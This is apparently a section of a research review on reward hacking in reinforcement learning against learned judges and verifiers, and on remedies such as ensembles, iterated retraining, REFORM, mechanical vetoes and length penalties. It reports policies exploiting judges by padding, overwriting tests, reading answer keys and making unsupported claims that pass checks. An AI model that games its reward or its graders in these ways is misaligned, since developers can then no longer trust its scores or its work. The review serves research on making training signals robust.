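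Comparisons within one study are more informative. When Huang and colleagues kept the policy and problems the same, training went wrong with their own fine-tuned verifier, but not with the rule-based checker or three other learned verifiers. In this study, adding a learned component created a risk of failure that the rules alone did not have.

### Exceptions on both sides

The run with the calibrated judge is an unusually clear success for a learned judge. The judge had no access to the answer key, yet the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% over the five checkpoints tested, and from 44.8% to 51.7% on the hardest problems. A policy trained on random rewards did no better than the untrained model, so the judge's verdicts caused the improvement. A policy trained on the answer key did no better than the judge-trained policy on any group of problems.

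It is less clear that calibration caused the improvement, because training against an ordinary version of the judge's score also improved the policy, and the difference between the two was too uncertain to show which worked better. Training also lasted only a hundred steps, and several of the failures in the table began later than that.

Other judges, such as the untuned verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiments, may have stayed reliable only because the policy was too weak to find their flaws, and a stronger policy might find them.

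Mechanical checkers failed mainly when a single shortcut worked on almost every problem, as with the list of trains, or when the policy could access the grader or the answers, as with the tests it could overwrite and the stored answer keys that Wahi's agents read.

Some scorers don't fit either category. A developer without an answer key can sample many answers from the policy and reward those that match the majority. This is a simple counting rule with no trained judge, but the policy itself produces the answers being counted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which this reward was right about 80% of the time at first and only 48% of the time some 260 steps later, even as the policy earned more reward.

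### Learned or exploitable

Gupta and Joshi call a false positive *exploitable* if it has a trigger that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. They argue that whether a verifier's false positives are exploitable matters more than how often the verifier errs or what family it belongs to.

The worked example supports them, since it gives the same result for a judge and a test suite with the same repeatable flaw. Their criterion also explains the exceptions better. The logic checker had an exploitable error and failed, while Zhang's incomplete tests had many errors but no common way to exploit them, and did little harm. Learned scorers also don't always make the more dangerous error of accepting wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and a rule-based checker accepted none. But in another test, the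 reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so it looks more like a strict answer checker.

Calling a judge "exploitable" can be circular, because the word explains nothing if people apply it only after a policy has exploited the judge. Researchers can avoid this by measuring, before training, how exposed the judge is to patterns they already know, but a strong policy may find one that nobody listed. "Learned" is a more practical label because a developer knows in advance whether it applies.

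Exploitability still explains a scorer's failure better than whether the scorer is learned, but knowing that a scorer is learned helps predict whether it is exploitable. There is good reason to expect a judge to have exploitable errors that nobody has found yet, because it accepts an open-ended variety of outputs, gives similar scores to similar ones, and usually rewards some features that the policy can produce without effort. We should expect such errors most in a judge that has to decide on its own whether an answer is right, as Wang's judges did, and less in one like xVerify that only compares the answer with a reference. A test suite deserves the same suspicion if one shortcut would pass most of its tasks, or if the policy can edit the tests.

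## Experiments on keeping a judge accurate during training

When a task has no answer key or test suite, developers generally have to train against a learned judge. Researchers have tried to make these judges harder to exploit by combining several of them, retraining them, using mechanical checks to override their scores, and changing how scores are converted into rewards.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

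An *ensemble* scores each output with several judges and combines the results, most simply by averaging. If all the judges are equally noisy, averaging divides the variance of the error by the number of effective votes in Kohli's formula. In the best-of-1000 example, the output picked by the noisy judge, with σ² = 3, had a gold reward of 1.6. Averaging five such judges with independent errors would raise this to 2.6, and a perfect judge would reach 3.2. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, five judges reach only 2.0, and adding more cannot raise the reward above about 2.2.

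Some shared errors are harmless. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that if all the judges overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount, the best response still scores highest. But averaging the judges' scores does not remove shared errors that vary from response to response, and a policy can exploit them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best under the biased average score.

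Averaging also lets one judge's large error outweigh the other scores. Suppose three judges give an exploit scores of 10, 3 and 3, and an honest answer 5, 5 and 4. The exploit has the higher average (5.3 against 4.7), but the honest answer has the higher minimum (4 against 3). Using the minimum as the reward is a form of *pessimistic* scoring, but it means a good answer loses reward if even one judge underrates it. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers who have to choose should err towards pessimism, since optimistic verifiers did more damage in their experiments.

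Two groups tested ensembles of reward models in 2023. One group, Coste and colleagues, combined them with pessimistic scoring in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) call the combination promising but note that averaging alone had brought limited improvement.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) examined how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on comparisons. Both pretraining and fine-tuning involve randomness, controlled by a number called the seed. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single reward models. But even the more varied ensembles didn't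 eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors on some outputs.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and so does running them all on every output. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one network with several small output layers, or a single model whose weights are the average of several other models' weights. Ensemble members that share most of their weights probably share more of their errors too, so some of these designs may give less protection.

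### Disagreement between rubric judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, applied ensembles to rubric-based training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical questions, using pairs of judges that rated each response from 1 to 5, and tested two alternatives to a plain average of the ratings.

One alternative gives more weight to confident judges. It uses the probabilities that each judge assigned to the five possible ratings to calculate the rating's mean and variance, then weights the mean by 1/(1 + variance). A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so the weighted average of the two judges is 3.67.

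When the judges disagree by more than 1.2 points on a response, the other alternative replaces that response's reward with the group's average. The response's advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on training.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
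| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

The plain average of two judges did worse than the better judge alone. Ignoring disagreements helped both pairs in the table, but with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini it helped only when combined with the confidence weights, and the score without them was 0.295. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could have favoured policies trained with it, but a judge from another model family ranked the same ensemble first.

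The gains may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. On a smaller set of questions, ignoring 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while a looser threshold that ignored only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Leaving out so few responses seems unlikely to do that much harm. The HealthBench confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs. The team trained each policy five times for a graduate-level science test. The best ensemble scored 0.412 on that test and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

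This method can't detect an exploit that fools both judges, because they agree. It also doesn't penalise an exploit that fools only one. The team warns that it may discard cases in which one judge correctly spots dangerous advice and the other misses it. The experiment compared final policies and did not track how the proxy gap changed, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble would withstand longer training.

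### Retraining the judge in rounds

A reward model usually learns from outputs of the untrained policy, few of which are very good. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason reward models become unreliable at high scores. Developers can respond by repeating the whole process. People compare new outputs from the current policy, and a new reward model trained on those comparisons supplies the reward for the next round. *RLHF Deciphered* calls this effective but expensive and slow.

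Wolf and colleagues followed the process for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. Most proxies had 70 million parameters. In each round, the team collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most versions with eight seeds.

The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and gold reward at the same KL divergence rose, although progress slowed after the third round. Gold reward turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats in the first round, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the original policy.

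Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. It also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so the gain can't be attributed to newer outputs alone. But a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so newer outputs helped even without extra data.

When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights gave steadier progress, but the worst runs still did not recover. Gao and colleagues had predicted extra gains from giving a continuing run a new proxy reward model at each stage. These results don't refute that prediction, because the policy had already overoptimised by the time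 it got a new reward model. Stopping each round earlier might have worked better.

Every version still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that further rounds would close the gap.

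The four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one graphics processor, even with models this small. Real projects also need new human labels every round. Pooling adds computation because each new reward model trains on more data than the last. The team therefore also tried averaging the reward models from all rounds, but with the smallest proxies this was no better than using the latest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum came close to the pooled-data results by the fourth round.

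Retraining can correct only errors that the labellers recognise. If a policy learns to fool them, they will label its tricks as good, and the next reward model will learn to reward those tricks. The experiment could not test this because the same gold model provided both the labels and the final scores. Agent developers also use retraining. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screen interface, describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts. The survey still lists robustness under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

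### REFORM searches for the judge's mistakes

Instead of waiting for a policy to find a judge's errors, developers can search for them beforehand. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced a method called REFORM that uses the reward model to guide the search:

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons in the usual way.
2. Select the 5% of comparisons with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential.
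3. For each one, write a good response that the reward model underrates. A language model trained to give good responses proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the method chooses among them for a low reward and fluent text. It repeats this token by token.
4. Write a bad response that the reward model overrates, using a language model trained on reversed preferences and choosing tokens for a high reward.
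5. Keep a new good response only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad response only if it scores above the original good one.
6. Add the corrected comparisons to the data and train a new reward model from scratch.

In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The response that labellers had rejected suggests cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules, which might cause an allergic reaction. It scores 0.73. REFORM produced a rambling, misspelt refusal that scored −3.56. The method counts the refusal as a good response because it is harmless, so the new reward model learns to rank it above the rejected response.

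On a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, REFORM increased the number of comparisons from 42,537 to 46,790, while a rival method needed 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the 7-billion-parameter reward models on responses with added padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. On average, the REFORM models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, although they did slightly worse with capital letters.

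Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on this dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test comparisons, so drops of this size could be due to chance. Retraining from scratch seems necessary. When the researchers only fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new comparisons, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely above guessing.

Gemini judged policies trained with the new reward models to be about as harmless as before, or slightly more so. This is weaker evidence than a test of overoptimisation, which would measure gold reward as optimisation pressure increased. Nobody checked the new labels by hand, so REFORM could teach a reward model to prefer harmless nonsense.

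The experiments covered only one round of search and retraining, so they can't show whether the gains persist over several. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that finding every failure may be infeasible. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking one exploit only briefly delayed the next, so there is reason to doubt that one round would be enough.

### Letting a mechanical check overrule the judge

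Many tasks allow some mechanical checks, even if none can measure overall quality. The simplest way to combine a check with a judge is to add their scores, but this can reward an output that failed the check.

Suppose a policy writes eight programs. Passing the check is worth 1, and only program A passes. The judge gives A a score of 0.2, program B 0.4 and the others 0, and the judge's score has a weight of 0.5. The veto in the table sets the whole reward to zero when a program fails the check.

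| Program | Sum of scores | Advantage | Reward with veto | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes) | 1.1 | +2.60 | 1.1 | +2.65 |
| B (fails) | 0.2 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Each of the other six (fail) | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.38 |

With the sum, GRPO reinforces program B even though it is broken. If A had also failed and scored 0, B's advantage would have been +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. With the veto, all eight advantages would have been zero.

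Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, train a single model both to write small programs and to use them as tools. Each program comes with a description of how to call it, and a check rejects the program if the function named in the description doesn't exist. In an early version, the share of programs that failed the structural checks fell from 34.9% at the first step to 2.6% at the fifth, then rose to 28.6% by the seventh. The researchers blame the rise on the judge giving partial credit to programs with a missing function, and they recommend a veto for such programs instead.

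Their explanation relies on failed programs collecting partial credit, but the system stopped those programs before the judge scored them. Tam and colleagues also describe a more plausible cause. Programs split into several functions had earned high rewards, and the policy took this style so far that the description no longer matched any of the functions. The judge was still useful in the final system, which set every reward to zero if it could not extract both a program and a description. Accuracy on new types of puzzle was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it.

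*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) tested a veto in an assistant for financial advisers. Three mechanical scores measured whether the agent named real tools, used all the required ones and entered the right parameters. Multiplying the scores lets a zero on any one of them veto the rest. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 0.9 have an average of 0.63 but a product of 0. Agents trained with the product made errors in 15% of their tool calls, compared with 22% for agents trained with a sum. None of the three scores came from a learned judge, so the result supports using a veto but doesn't show how much it protects a judge.

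*What Broke & Why* (2026) also compared a plain sum of reward terms with a reward in which correctness controlled the other terms. Training was worse with the plain sum. But removing the other terms made training collapse, and the agent called its tools excessively. Fixing the strength of the correctness control, instead of adapting it during training, also worked badly, so a correctness veto needs careful design.

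In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), search agents earn rubric points only if their final answer is correct. The paper warns that giving these points to every attempt can reinforce wrong answers when few attempts in a group are correct, which often happens early in training.

A strict veto leaves the policy with nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) instead sorts outputs by whether a rule-based verifier accepts them, then uses a reward model to rank the outputs within each group. This gives the policy a signal even when it solves nothing, but the reward model's errors can then determine which failures training reinforces. The paper acknowledges that these errors remain exploitable and that running both scorers adds computation to training. The method also depends on the verifier being right, and rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers.

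A veto can catch only the errors that its check covers. In the financial assistant, one agent wrote that a client "may be losing confidence in the market" after a withdrawal. The agent had no evidence for this, but the statement passed the compliance check, which looked for forbidden promises and recommendations. On the search tasks that Froger and colleagues studied, the exact checks had almost nothing to examine, so the agents only had to fool the judge.

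Wahi applied the same principle to systems that rewrite prompts, where the judge can never overrule a mechanical rejection. Over about 50 rounds of rewriting, the mechanical rules rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also added test cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score would reveal cheating. But mechanical rules could not fix some of the judge's errors. For one contract, the judge failed an agent because it reported an illegal three-year term instead of a stray semicolon.

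### Reshaping the reward and limiting the policy

When developers know what a judge overrates, they can change the reward to compensate. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) confirmed that rubrics encourage padding when they mostly list things to include. Its reward also accounts for precision, using a model that predicts which parts of a response the rubric requires.

Suppose one reply meets 80% of a rubric and 80% of its statements are needed. A padded reply meets 90% of the rubric, but only 30% of its statements are needed. The padded reply scores higher on coverage alone, but the earlier formula for combining precision and recall gives it 0.45 and the first reply 0.80.

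Compared with a reward for coverage alone, the new reward improved results by 5.7 percentage points on criteria about what a response should leave out, and hardly changed results on criteria about what to include. It also did better than other rubric-based rewards when judges compared responses without a rubric. If the judge accepts a false statement as meeting a criterion, the new reward treats that statement as needed and can't correct the error. The model that predicts which parts are needed can also make exploitable errors.

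A length penalty can discourage padding with fewer resources. In the rubric experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, training against GPT-4o-mini produced responses averaging about 3,900 characters. With a length penalty, the average fell to about 1,800 and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But the test cut responses off at about 4,000 characters, and 43% of the responses without the penalty reached that limit, so the score may have risen only because more responses fitted within it.

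The team also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This restricts the policy without using a KL penalty. Responses became less than half as long and the score was almost the same, at 0.295. But LoRA restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones, and with one of the judge ensembles it lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.295.

Capping the score helps only if the judge ranks exploits above correct answers. In the earlier example with a hard prompt, the judge scored exploits at 1 and correct answers at 0.9, and accuracy eventually fell towards zero. Capping all scores at 0.9 would make the two equal, so accuracy would settle at 17%, as in the first version of that example.

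### Less error, less pressure or more time?

| Remedy | Main effect | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several judges | Reduces error | Errors the judges share |
| Using the lowest score, or ignoring disagreements | Reduces the reward for errors that only some judges make | Errors the judges share |
| Retraining on new outputs | Reduces error on those outputs | Errors the labellers make, and errors on outputs not yet seen |
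| REFORM | Reduces the errors it finds | Errors outside its search |
| Mechanical veto | Removes the reward for failures the check detects | Errors on outputs that pass |
| Precision term or length penalty | Reduces the reward for padding | Most other errors |
| LoRA or a KL penalty | Limits pressure | All of the judge's errors |

The hard-prompt example also shows when reducing the judge's error prevents failure and when it only delays it. At the start, 0.1% of outputs are correct and 0.5% are exploits. Suppose a remedy makes the judge reject nine in ten exploits, so that the exploits it still accepts make up 0.05% of outputs. If the judge scores these the same as correct answers, final accuracy is 67% instead of 17%, however long training continues.

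If the judge still prefers exploits, scoring them 1 and correct answers 0.9, peak accuracy rises from 8% to 40% and comes later, at a pressure of about 9.8 instead of 7.5. Accuracy then falls towards zero as before, so the developer still has to stop training near the peak. A KL penalty can act like early stopping, and the warning signal from the policy's own probabilities may help the developer decide when to stop.

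In the iterated training runs, failure came later but still happened, so they look more like this second case. Debate also kept the judge accurate for longer, though that experiment changed the learning rate too. With some reasoning judges, the failure only moved to where the gold model couldn't detect it. A veto can prevent failure permanently, but only for errors its check detects. Developers can combine remedies that leave different errors, such as a veto and fresh labels, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error.
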